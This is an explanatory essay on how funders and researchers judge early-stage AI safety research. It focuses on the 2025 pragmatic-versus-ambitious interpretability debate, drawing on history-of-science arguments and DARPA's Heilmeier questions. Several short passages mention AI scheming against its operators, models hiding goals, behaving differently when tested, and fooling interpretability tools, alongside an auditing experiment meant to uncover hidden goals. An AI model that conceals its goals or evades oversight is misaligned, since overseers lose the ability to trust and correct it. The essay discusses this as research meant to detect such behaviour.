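# Judging Early-Stage AI Safety Research Whose Uses Cannot Yet Be Foreseen

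## What is being judged, and why researchers disagree

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of this research is early-stage, meaning it begins before its methods have settled and before anyone can name a reliable use for its results. Funders and laboratories still have to choose among such projects, and they disagree about how. One camp holds that the greatest breakthroughs never had a foreseeable use, so nobody should demand one. Another wants researchers to explain how each project's results could reduce risk, and a third relies on quick empirical tests.

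The disagreement became explicit on 1 December 2025, when Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer them completely. It would instead work on problems that bear directly on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and measure its progress by tests on present-day models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) called full reverse-engineering one bet among several. They claimed that the next researcher to enter the field would probably do more good elsewhere, not that work on full reverse-engineering should stop. Nanda's shift began before the announcement. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summed it up as a move from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance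 of medium big deal".

Critics soon responded. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, commented under the announcement that it is nearly impossible to justify the most important breakthroughs in advance. On 5 December, Leo Gao (2025) defended complete understanding as the goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. Four days later, David Bau (2025) published *In Defense of Curiosity*, a plea for curiosity-driven research that he had first given as a talk at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The split remained in November 2026, when *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, listed "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability as two of its six research orientations.

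### The research in dispute

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network but do not specify what it learns, so researchers have to find that out afterwards. In a well-known 2022 example, researchers asked how a small language model picks the right name to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They traced the behaviour to more than two dozen attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Even then, as Gao points out, they did not try to explain another main type of component in the model. Full reverse-engineering would mean explaining everything a model does, without such gaps.

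Interpretability was clearly early-stage research in 2020, when Chris Olah and his colleagues launched the "Circuits" programme, proposing that networks consist of understandable features joined by understandable algorithms. The field is still at an early stage in some respects. Researchers have since extracted features from models with billions of parameters, but Barez and colleagues organise their 2026 survey around whether understanding models makes them safer, and they think it is unclear whether current methods can handle the most serious failures.

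A theory of impact, which many researchers call a theory of change, is a stated chain of steps from a project's results to the good it should do. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalled one of the field's older theories, which was to reverse-engineer the model fully and then say for certain that it contains no deception. Writing the chain out makes it easier to attack. One commenter on Gao's post objected that ruling out hidden structure would require a full account of the AI system, which no person could hold because the system absorbs so much of the world's detail.

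Basic research, such as Niels Bohr's search for a model of the atom, aims to understand something, with no particular use in view. Targeted research is research that a funder commissions to solve a named problem. *Pasteur's Quadrant*, a review of a book by the political scientist Donald Stokes, gives the example of Louis Pasteur's work for French makers of wine, beer and vinegar, who wanted better production processes. While working on their problem, Pasteur discovered that some microbes live without oxygen, a major finding in biology.

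### Why "basic" and "useful" are not opposites

Pasteur's case fits poorly with the usual picture of research as a line from basic to applied. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, traces that picture to Vannevar Bush, who ran American science during the Second World War and set out a plan for its peacetime funding in 1945. Scientists wanted to keep the government's money but shed its control, and Bush's report served both aims. It said that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends, but that this research nonetheless sets the pace of technological improvement. Bush also warned that when basic and applied research mix, applied research drives out basic.

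Stokes asked where Pasteur belongs on the line. The middle is wrong, because Pasteur was not half-hearted about either aim. He belongs at both ends, which no single point on a line allows. Stokes therefore bent the line at its midpoint into two axes, one for how far a researcher seeks fundamental understanding and the other for how far the researcher seeks use. Both are matters of degree, but he simplified them into yes or no:

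| | Not seeking use | Seeking use |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeking understanding** | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Not seeking understanding** | No name given | Pure applied research (Edison) |

Stokes left the fourth cell unnamed but insisted that it is not empty; the University of Notre Dame's *Pasteurs Quadrant* gives birdwatching as an example. Many other researchers belong in Pasteur's cell. Keynes wanted to understand how economies work at the deepest level so that he could relieve the misery of economic depression. Irving Langmuir studied the surfaces of components that General Electric manufactured, which won him a Nobel Prize for the physics and laid the basis for patents that protected the company's market.

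The table classifies motives and does not predict success. *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* points out, against some of Stokes's admirers, that he did not rank Pasteur's cell above the others or ask governments to favour it. The review *Pasteur's Quadrant* raises a fair objection to the table, arguing that a project at any given moment is after either a discovery or an invention, and that the best laboratories switch quickly between the two, as the inventors of the transistor did. A commenter replied that what matters is whether the researchers had applications in mind when they began the fundamental part, and that this is clearest when they are still asking for money. The reply seems more useful to a funder than the objection, since a funder has only the proposal to go on.

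Applied to the quarrel of December 2025, the table shows that the sides are not simply "basic" and "useful". Gao sits with Pasteur: he wants deep understanding because he expects safety methods that rest on it to keep working when AI systems change. The DeepMind team has moved some way towards Edison, in that it will settle for partial understanding where that does the job. Both want use. Bau comes closest to Bohr, at least in his talk, where he urges colleagues to ask what thinking is even if no practical reason exists to answer. (His own laboratory also works on detecting deception in AI systems.)

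### What "paid off" can mean

People who say a research programme succeeded may mean that it produced true knowledge, that somebody used the knowledge, or that the use reduced risk. A programme can achieve some of these without the others. Nanda separates the first two when he says he wants insights that are both true and useful, and that an insight can easily be one without the other.

Some of the disagreement over interpretability comes from this ambiguity. Gao measures progress by explanations. The 2022 study needed more than two dozen attention heads, each made up of 64 channels, to explain a behaviour. His group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although it does so in models that it trained from scratch to be easier to read. Nanda and colleagues would measure progress by results on practical tasks, and they want ambitious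 work to be judged the same way. Someone could accept Gao's result and still share the DeepMind team's disappointment.

The gap between use and reduced risk is wider, as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers that people prefer. Safety researchers did much to develop the method, first on simple behaviours in toy environments and later on language models. It plainly worked. OpenAI reported that its labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which drew on these techniques, brought them into use on an enormous scale. It is less clear whether RLHF reduced risk. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) argues that the launch of ChatGPT was among the events that most accelerated AI, bringing many billions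 of dollars into a race that safety researchers had hoped would be slow.

On that account, RLHF produced true knowledge but failed to make the world safer. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, disagrees. He argues that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead, and that holding RLHF back would have delayed progress but made it more abrupt later. The labellers' preferences count against the first reply because, as Ngo notes, the larger model had also learned from examples of good answers. The second reply is much harder to test because it depends on how AI would have developed without RLHF. Ngo warns that people who want to build something can easily imagine that abstaining would have made things worse. He does not claim to be confident that faster progress has been bad for the world. RLHF is also a standard safety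 measure in today's models, so a full account would have to weigh that benefit against the acceleration.

### Three signs visible at the start

Someone deciding whether a project should begin cannot yet see any of these outcomes and has to look for signs instead. Three signs come up repeatedly.

A striking phenomenon is a surprising, repeatable observation that current theory does not explain. Thomas Edison observed one when he heated a filament in a vacuum and found a current flowing across the gap. He recorded it in his notebook and went back to working on electric lighting. Stokes repeats a historian's remark that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had tried to understand the effect. Researchers who think that uses cannot be foreseen tend to trust striking phenomena as a sign of promising research, because an unexplained observation shows that there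 is something to learn, even before anyone can say how the knowledge would be used.

People who demand a theory of impact look for an end-state plan, which is a description of the finished solution that researchers can work backwards from to decide what to do now. One such description is "Know every computation in the model, and check that none of them is deceptive." From this, researchers can conclude that they need methods which leave nothing out. A theory of impact runs forward, from a project's results to the good they should do, so a project can have one even if nobody knows what a complete solution would look like.

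Fast feedback means tests that show within days or weeks whether an idea works. The DeepMind team trusts this sign most and usually seeks it through a proxy task. A proxy task is an objective task that researchers can attempt today, and success at it should show progress towards a more distant goal.

Few people in the dispute rely on a single sign. Nanda and colleagues begin their more focused projects with a theory of impact and only then choose a test. Gao is ambitious, but he also says that a field needs good feedback to stay healthy, and that his own gets it from measures of how faithfully an explanation accounts for a model's behaviour. He adds that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures anyone can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. He and the DeepMind team disagree here less about the value of quick tests than about what the tests should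 measure.

### Judging without hindsight

In Edison's laboratory, the Edison effect was an oddity that did nothing to improve a lamp. It looks like a missed opportunity to anyone who knows about electrons. In hindsight, people remember the observation that mattered and forget the equally odd ones that led nowhere.

It can also leave out the reasons people had at the time. Bau wrote that Galileo turned his telescope to the sky out of simple curiosity. A reader objected that Galileo had long wrestled with the great scientific questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and rewrote a paragraph. The correction matters for funding because the historical Galileo could have named in a proposal the question he meant to settle, even if he could not have named a use.

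Claims that a failure was foreseeable need similar care. One commenter on the DeepMind announcement called the disappointing results of mechanistic interpretability entirely foreseeable, and he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open safety problems for that reason. Still, this is one forecast, and Gao would deny that the outcome is settled. The verdict also depends on how long the work is given to become useful. The DeepMind team wants its work to produce results within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five. A commenter on Gao's post thought that "promising" should cover work that could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

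The choice of cases also affects the answer. Backward tracing starts from a successful invention and lists the earlier research it depended on. It can show that a striking phenomenon or a clear plan was present at the beginning, but not how often the same sign was present in projects that failed. Forward tracing starts from a set of funded projects and records the outcome of each one, including the failures, which is much closer to the position of a funder choosing among proposals.

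## The case for research whose uses cannot be foreseen

A funder could ask every applicant for a theory of impact and turn away those who have none. Richard Ngo thinks this would turn away the most valuable research of all. In his comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how an understanding of mechanics or evolution would change the world. Then he asks them to imagine the two men doing so before they had found their theories, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Set out in steps, his argument is roughly this:

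1. The people behind the most important breakthroughs could not have stated a theory of impact in advance.
2. Anyone who demands a theory of impact will therefore reject work like theirs.
3. AI safety needs work like theirs.
4. AI safety should therefore not demand a theory of impact.

Ngo does not spell out the third step, and he calls the picture of Newton and Darwin a provocative version of his view. His milder claim is that open-ended curiosity often drives important science, and that researchers who keep asking about impact, comparative advantage and ten-year payoffs steer themselves away from it. This claim could be true even if Newton could have written an excellent proposal.

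Newton could perhaps have named a use for his work. Charles II founded the Royal Observatory at Greenwich in 1675, twelve years before Newton published the *Principia*, to help sailors find their longitude. One promising method needed accurate predictions of the Moon's position, so a theory of how the Moon moves had an obvious use. Newton could have given a funder that one plausible use, but he could not have forecast the main benefits, which came from what engineers later did with his mechanics. Darwin is the better example for Ngo, because it is hard to think of any use he could have named when he began.

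### What Ngo wants more of

Ngo also complained in his comment that much of AI safety had become "marginalist". Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress in the world comes that way. Ngo later regretted the word and replaced it with a distinction between political, engineering and science-type work.

Political work, in this sense, pays off mainly by persuading people. Ngo's examples include alarming demonstrations, forecasts and many tests of what models can do. Engineering-type work tries to make models better aligned using whatever techniques seem to help, and he accepted that it includes much of what most people would call science. Science-type work could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He thinks ambitious interpretability was an attempt at science, whereas pragmatic interpretability is an attempt at engineering that may end up mostly political. For example,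 a project to stop models behaving differently when tested could help fix them, or it could end up gathering evidence for politicians and lab leaders.

He says another mark of science-type work is that if it succeeds, people will know in advance that it has. This is compatible with his claim about Newton and Darwin, because people can know that a theory works without knowing what it will be used for. Astronomers could use Newton's theory to predict a comet's return decades ahead without knowing the theory's other uses. Likewise, people might come to trust a safety method that followed from a sound theory of intelligence before they had to rely on it.

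Ngo does not think that everyone will die without such a theory. He thinks engineering-type work may reduce risk, but only if people get lucky, and that it can also do harm. The two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to him are mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. Here his case depends less on whether anyone can foresee uses than on the claim that deep understanding is safer to pursue than partial fixes, which someone could accept even if they rejected the argument about Newton.

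### Galileo's telescope

Bau makes the case for curiosity with a story about glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, which Bau calls "pragmatic glassmaking" and admires. In October 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker named Hans Lipperhey applied for a patent on the spyglass. Galileo heard of it the following June, built his own within days and soon improved its magnification from threefold to twentyfold. He used it to show Venetian senators ships that were fifty miles away, and they saw its military value and doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky and discovered moons circling Jupiter.

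Bau compares interpretability researchers to Galileo. Philosophers long had only one example of rational thought, the human mind, but he argues that AI is now a second, and researchers can take it apart and inspect every calculation. He wants them to spend some of their time studying what thinking is, as well as doing practical work such as detecting lies. But he thinks the most important interpretability research is the kind that helps people keep understanding the world as AI becomes more capable.

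One reader, Davi, reminded Bau that Galileo had a great question in mind, and concluded that revolutions in how people see the world come from "grounded and purposeful curiosity". Bau replied that he did not mean to recommend idle musing. Another reader, Dan, noted that the telescope had let people answer questions about the planets that they could previously only speculate about.

The corrected story supports a narrower policy than letting researchers pursue any interest. Galileo had an important open question and a new instrument that might answer it, and a well-informed patron could have recognised both in 1609. He also owed the instrument to craftsmen who wanted to sell spectacles, and senators raised his salary because they wanted to use it to see ships. The discovery of Jupiter's moons had a proposed use within a few years, when Galileo offered them to the Spanish crown as a clock for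 finding longitude. French surveyors later used them to correct the map of France.

### Flexner, Bush and Polanyi

The general argument is much older than AI safety. Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study, gave the best-known version in a 1939 magazine essay, *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*. He had asked George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful scientific worker. Eastman chose Marconi, for radio. Flexner replied that Marconi's share was almost negligible, because James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves and Heinrich Hertz had detected them, and after that somebody was bound to build a radio. According to Flexner, neither Maxwell nor Hertz cared whether his work was useful.

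Like Bau, Flexner portrayed his hero as a little too detached from practical uses. In the 1860s Maxwell helped to establish the standard of electrical resistance that telegraph engineers needed, so he knew that electricity was useful. But he was not trying to invent radio, and it would have been absurd to demand that he explain how his equations would lead to it. Flexner also admitted that scholars left to themselves would waste some money and that a few would be harmless cranks. He thought the freedom was worth these losses but did not estimate how large they would be.

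Vannevar Bush's 1945 report, *Science: The Endless Frontier*, argued that some fraction of basic research is certain to produce highly useful discoveries, although nobody can accurately predict the results of any one investigation. Similarly, an insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn without knowing which. Bush concluded that government should fund a great deal of basic research, steadily over many years, and leave scientists to choose their subjects. But his claim would hold even if some kinds of basic research were far more productive than others and a funder could tell which, just as insurers know that thatched houses burn more often than brick ones.

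Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that scientists should choose what to study. He compared science to a large jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish as fast as possible. If each helper works alone on a separate copy, the group gains very little. If one person directs everybody, the group is limited by that person's judgement. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, because each time someone fits a piece, the others can see which steps it makes possible. Polanyi thought that scientists likewise coordinate by adjusting to each other's results, and that a planner who tried to steer them towards practical goals would only hinder them. Science advances by unpredictable steps, he wrote, and its practical benefits are by-products of those steps, which makes them "doubly unpredictable".

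In January 1945, someone on a BBC discussion programme asked Michael Polanyi and Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any. The atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima seven months later. The story shows that clever people can miss a use for a long time, but nuclear physicists had been discussing such a bomb since 1939, which weakens the example. The use was unforeseeable when Einstein published the theory in 1905, but fairly obvious to specialists once they knew that uranium atoms could split.

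Polanyi expected scientists to judge one another's work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality, which they can assess without naming a use. He did not conclude that funders should treat all proposals alike. Such judgments depend on a field agreeing about what counts as progress. Interpretability has not reached that agreement, since Gao and the DeepMind team differ on the question.

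### Can anyone tell which areas are fertile?

Karl Popper seemed to offer a proof that such judgements must fail. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict by scientific methods what science will discover. Suppose someone predicts today that physicists will find a certain theory in ten years, and gives both the theory and good grounds for believing it. That person already has the theory, so physicists will not discover it in ten years. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with a Stone Age man who predicts the invention of the wheel. When his friend asks what a wheel is, he has to describe the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents it.

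Popper's argument works only against predictions that contain the discovery itself. In 1609, anyone could have predicted that people would learn a great deal by pointing a telescope at the planets, without knowing what they would see. Dmitri Mendeleev went further in 1871, when he left gaps in his periodic table for three undiscovered elements and predicted their main properties. Chemists found all three within fifteen years. Popper was arguing against grand theories of history, and he accepted that his argument leaves room for many kinds of prediction about society. A funder only needs to know which areas are likely to produce discoveries, and Popper's argument does not rule that out.

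The podcaster Dwarkesh, writing after an interview with the physicist Michael Nielsen, argues from the history of science that people can almost never judge fertility in practice. In 1846 astronomers explained the odd path of Uranus by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune almost exactly where they had calculated it would be. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from predictions, so astronomers looked for another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, and this search seemed as reasonable at the start as the first. But Vulcan did not exist, and the discrepancy remained until Einstein's general relativity explained it in 1915.

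Some ideas also need defenders who ignore the evidence against them for a very long time. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chemists measured chlorine's at about 35.5, and better measurements only strengthened the evidence against him. Prout's followers blamed impurities that no chemist could remove. Scientists took about a century to discover that his followers had been nearly right. Natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, which are atoms of different weight that are chemically almost identical. Dwarkesh concludes that society should invest in rival research programmes simultaneously, and that this requires individual scientists who are unreasonably stubborn about their own.

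These examples show that expert judgement is fallible, but not that it is worthless. Dwarkesh himself mentions a good reason for preferring Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's in 1543, when it was neither simpler nor more accurate. Copernicus's theory naturally implied that planets would sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky, whereas Ptolemy had to add this motion by hand. Dwarkesh also notes that Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection at about the same time, and that both credited the geologist Charles Lyell, whose work implied that the Earth was old enough for evolution to have happened. When two people reach the same idea independently, the field was probably ready for it, and someone who knew the geology might have suspected this. A funder with more proposals than money cannot invest in everything, so the advice to do so is best taken as a warning against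 putting the whole budget into one programme.

### The rocket-alignment dialogue

A classic version of the argument in AI safety is *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a 2018 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky that explains why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, worked on abstract mathematics. It is set in a world where people want to send a rocket to the Moon but nobody has worked out calculus or the laws of motion. Alfonso supposes that engineers will aim at the Moon and correct the course on the way. Beth's institute is trying to find out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth for ever, assuming that the Earth is a perfect sphere without air.

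Alfonso objects that nobody plans to travel by cannonball. Beth agrees and explains that her colleagues are trying to become less confused, not designing a flight. They cannot yet describe a correct path even in the simplest case they can imagine, so they cannot tell whether a plan for the real journey would work.

Unlike Ngo's Newton, Beth knows exactly what her research is for. She wants to get a rocket to the Moon, and she can say what stands in the way. She has no end-state plan because she does not yet understand enough to describe the finished solution. A funder could therefore reject Ngo's argument, insist on a theory of impact and still fund Beth.

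Yudkowsky's readers already know Newton's mechanics, so they can see that the cannonball is the right toy problem, while Alfonso cannot. A researcher whose toy problem led nowhere could make all the same arguments as Beth. The dialogue explains well why abstract work may be necessary, but offers little help in deciding whether a particular piece of abstract work is necessary.

### Counting the failures

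These arguments all rely on examples of successful research, which alone cannot show whether projects with no foreseeable use are more likely to succeed. Suppose a funder supports 1,000 projects, of which 900 have no foreseeable use and 100 have one, and every project has a 1% chance of success. On average, ten projects will succeed, and nine of them will have had no foreseeable use at the start. A historian could truthfully report that 90% of the successes had no foreseeable use, but only because 90% of the projects had none.

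The historian's figure would stay high even if a foreseeable use helped a great deal. In this table, the first two columns give the assumed odds and the last column gives the historian's figure:

| Chance of success with a foreseeable use (100 projects) | Chance of success without one (900 projects) | Expected successes, foreseen and unforeseen | Share unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1 and 9 | 90% |
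| 3% | 1% | 3 and 9 | 75% |
| 9% | 1% | 9 and 9 | 50% |

In the last row, a project with a foreseeable use is nine times as likely to succeed as one without, yet half of all successes come from projects without one. Anyone counting unexpected useful results therefore also needs to know how many projects of each kind began.

Part of Ngo's argument still holds. Suppose each of 1,000 projects has a 1% chance of success, and only 100 of them have a foreseeable use. If the funder can afford all 1,000, requiring a foreseeable use loses nine of the ten expected successes. If the funder can afford only 100, the requirement loses nothing, because any 100 projects will produce one success on average. How much harm the requirement does depends on whether the funder would have money left after funding the good projects with a foreseeable use.

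Ngo could offer a better defence, that he was talking about the most important breakthroughs and that successes differ enormously in size. If an unforeseen success were worth twenty times as much as a foreseen one, a 1% chance of an unforeseen success would be worth more than a 9% chance of a foreseen one. But this defence needs evidence that unforeseen successes are that much larger on average. Newton and Darwin are not such evidence, because people choose them as examples for being the largest successes anyone can think of.

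### Mazes that punish the direct route

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley ran a fair test of both strategies by applying them to the same problem and counting the failures of each. A small neural network steered each simulated robot through a maze. A program bred new networks by copying the highest-scoring ones with random changes, and each run could try up to 250,000 networks. In one version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. In the other, called novelty search, it scored higher the farther it finished from places where other robots had ended up, and it got no credit for approaching the goal.

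The hard maze had dead ends that came close to the goal. The program solved it in 3 of 40 runs when it rewarded closeness to the goal, in 4 when it picked parents at random, and in 39 when it used novelty search. Rewarding closeness filled the dead ends with robots, because leaving one meant moving away from the goal and scoring lower. Under novelty search, reaching a dead end stopped earning a reward once a few robots had done it, so the search moved on.

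Lehman and Stanley later extended the lesson to science and much else in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). The experiment shows that rewarding apparent progress can be no better than ignoring the goal. This is a warning for AI safety, where a project that makes today's models look better behaved may lead to a dead end. But two features of the maze limit how far the result generalizes.

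The maze was small and had walls, so a robot could end up in only so many kinds of place, and a search for new ones had to reach the goal eventually. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall and let robots wander into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. Science looks more like the maze with the open wall, since one can study an unlimited number of new and pointless things. Experiments also cost far more than simulated robots. Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials on average to solve the hard maze, and no funder of AI safety can pay for 35,000 projects.

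The result also depends on how the losing version measured progress. It rewarded straight-line closeness to the goal, ignoring walls. A theory of impact is more like a proposed route, and a good route can begin by leading away from the goal. Someone with a map of the maze could have rewarded progress along the correct path and would probably have beaten novelty search easily. The experiment is therefore evidence against funding whatever already resembles the finished product. It is evidence against plans only to the extent that they rest on a mistaken understanding of the problem, as they often do in early-stage research.

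### Curiosity can also do harm

If nobody can foresee the benefits of research, its harms may be just as hard to foresee. Polanyi's example of an unforeseen use was the atomic bomb. Flexner considered this problem in 1939 and blamed destructive uses of science on human folly rather than on the intentions of scientists. Scientists may not be to blame, but a funder who wants to reduce risk still has to care whether the research leads to harm.

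Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his early work on cryptocurrency, challenged Ngo in the thread under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He agreed that curiosity often drives great science, but asked whether it had also been the main driver of AI progress, at least until commercial motives took over in the past few years, and so helped create the danger safety researchers face. He said he would hesitate to tell even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, and added that some of his own interests, including cryptocurrency, may have done more harm than good.

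Dai worries about some safety research as well as research that makes AI more capable. A month earlier, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai had argued that solving a safety problem can be harmful. Company leaders are unlikely to release an AI system with a problem they understand. Once researchers solve that problem, the release comes sooner, leaving less time to deal with problems the leaders do not understand. On this view, a curious researcher who happens to solve an easily understood problem may make the world less safe. This argument assumes that leaders hold back when they see an unsolved problem. One commenter doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

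Ngo replied that Dai had blamed the wrong motive. He said that researchers in the first decades of AI were trying to understand cognition, but that with the rise of deep learning, and especially very large models, the field put that aim on hold and pursued scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to the past, and proposed a test. If he is right, there should be many researchers who stayed away from deep learning because it gave no insight into cognition. He suspected that there were, but had not checked.

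Ngo may be right that the race to build larger models owed little to curiosity, but curiosity helped produce the method those models use. Geoffrey Hinton, who did as much as anyone to make deep learning work, has often said he wanted to find out how the brain works.

Dai would rather people reason carefully about consequences, because he thinks the world now changes too fast for them to rely on simple virtues such as curiosity. He suspects those virtues worked better when people had more time to learn from mistakes. Yet he concedes that people are very bad at this kind of reasoning. Ngo replied that this is a reason to prefer strategies that need less of it, and that humanity has solved many big problems without much of it. Neither man's argument requires a funder to ignore harm they can already foresee. A proposal with no foreseeable use may still have an obvious misuse, such as making AI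 systems more capable, and a funder can ask about that without demanding a theory of impact.

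## The case for demanding a theory of impact

People who demand a theory of impact want researchers to start from the goal and work backwards. The researcher names the end state, the obstacle in its way, a result that would remove the obstacle, and an experiment that could yield the result. One example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people who run it. The chain looks roughly like this:

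- End state: developers catch a scheming AI before it does harm.
- Obstacle: they cannot tell what goals a powerful model is hiding.
- Result: a method that reliably uncovers hidden goals.
- Experiment: train a model to have a hidden goal, give it to researchers who do not know the goal, and see whether they can find it.

Researchers have run this experiment, and Nanda and colleagues admire it. But they point out that the people looking for the goal had a set of training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious, so some of them succeeded with essentially a clever text search. Developers facing a model that was really scheming might have no such documents. The weak link is therefore between the experiment and the result, and a reviewer could spot it before anyone ran the experiment.

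### The Heilmeier questions

The best-known checklist of this kind comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions that its staff still use to assess every proposed programme. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* gives them in full; in substance they are:

1. What are you trying to do? (No jargon.)
2. How do people do it today, and where does that fall short?
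3. What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
4. Who cares, and what difference would success make?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it has worked?

On the last question, UC Davis, in *Eight questions of Heilmeier Catechism*, tells grant writers to plan progress checks as well as a final test of success. The checks let a funder stop a failing project before it has spent the whole budget. ARPA-H, a newer American health research agency, has added questions about how a programme will reach everyone who needs it and how people might misperceive or misuse it, according to the University of Rochester's *ARPA-H Heilmeier Catechism* (2024). The question about misuse partly addresses Wei Dai's worry about research that does harm.

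Only the fourth question is about impact, and an applicant can answer it without naming a practical use. Maxwell could have replied that physicists cared, and that success would give them one theory of electricity and magnetism. But a funder who took the question to be about practical uses could easily turn away important work, as Heilmeier's own career shows. His research at the electronics company RCA in the 1960s helped lay the foundation for liquid-crystal displays. An Austrian botanist, Friedrich Reinitzer, had discovered liquid crystals in 1888, when he noticed that a substance related to cholesterol seemed to melt twice. Unlike Heilmeier, Reinitzer could not have told a funder what liquid crystals might be good for.

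### A weak demand and a strong one

A funder can make a weak demand, asking the applicant to name one plausible use for the results, or a strong demand, asking for an end-state plan. Beth, the researcher in Yudkowsky's rocket dialogue, would meet only the weak one. The strong demand makes most sense where the basic science is already known. Apollo's planners could work from Newton's mechanics, but the people who launched the War on Cancer had no comparable theory of cancer.

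In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worked out what fully reverse-engineering a model would require. He supposed that human concepts would let researchers describe a model in up to a thousand times less space than the model itself. A model with a trillion parameters would then need an explanation of at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Researchers would also have to be able to explain almost any randomly chosen part of the model very well. He thought the field was very far from this, because researchers had usually chosen to explain parts that suited their methods. If AI systems read the 200,000 pages for us, people would need some other reason to trust those systems.

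### Why small steps count in favour

Rohin Shah argues for what Ngo called "marginalist" work on the grounds that the "vast, vast majority" of the world's progress comes from it. Anyone who thinks such work can succeed should therefore lean towards it. In road safety, for example, seat belts, better roads, drink-driving laws and many other measures have cut deaths per mile driven in the United States by more than 90% since the early 1920s. None of these solved the problem alone, but the people who proposed them could say exactly what they were for. Incremental work usually has a foreseeable use because it improves something people already do.

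Later in the same thread, Shah argued that in complex situations the chance of success tends to follow a logistic curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If the current chance of success is *p*, a small improvement raises it in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 1%, so the same improvement raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%. Ngo thinks that AI will probably not end in catastrophe, but that the risk is not negligible. Shah found it odd that someone with this view expected so little from incremental work.

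He saw ways to hold both opinions. Someone might think that, whatever anyone does, there is a 70% chance that things will almost certainly go well and a 30% chance that they will almost certainly go badly. The world would then be at one of the flat ends of the curve, and nobody would know which. Ngo's own answer was that he is more willing than Shah to say that a large group of people doing incremental work will not reliably make things better. Road engineers also had millions of crashes to learn from, an advantage AI safety researchers will not have if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

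Shah's argument supports only the weak demand. In 2023 he wrote that he does not usually "backchain too hard" from theories of change to current work, because he finds it very hard to predict which tools several more years of interpretability research will produce.

### Interpretability under examination

That comment replied to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the most thorough attempt to judge a field of AI safety by its theories of impact. Segerie examined Nanda's list of twenty such theories and rejected most of them.

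His broadest objection was that, for almost any purpose, some other method would probably work better than interpretability. He thought that if DeepMind announced it had caught a model deceiving people, it would much more likely have done so by ordinary prompting than by interpretability alone. He also attacked the plan of listing every feature in a model and checking that none is dangerous. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a dangerous object. Danger depends on how the parts of a model work together and on what the model does in the world, so a complete list of parts would not show whether it is safe. The best theory of impact he could find was outreach, because interpretability attracted students to AI safety, though he thought most of them should then work on something else.

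Abram Demski, another safety researcher, replied that much of this amounted to saying that existing work was unimpressive, which is no objection to a theory about what better work could do. Segerie had also objected that interpretability might help people build more capable AI, and that a model trained against an interpretability tool might learn to fool it. Shah noticed that both objections apply to almost any technique for building aligned models. They therefore don't help a funder who wants to build such models choose between projects.

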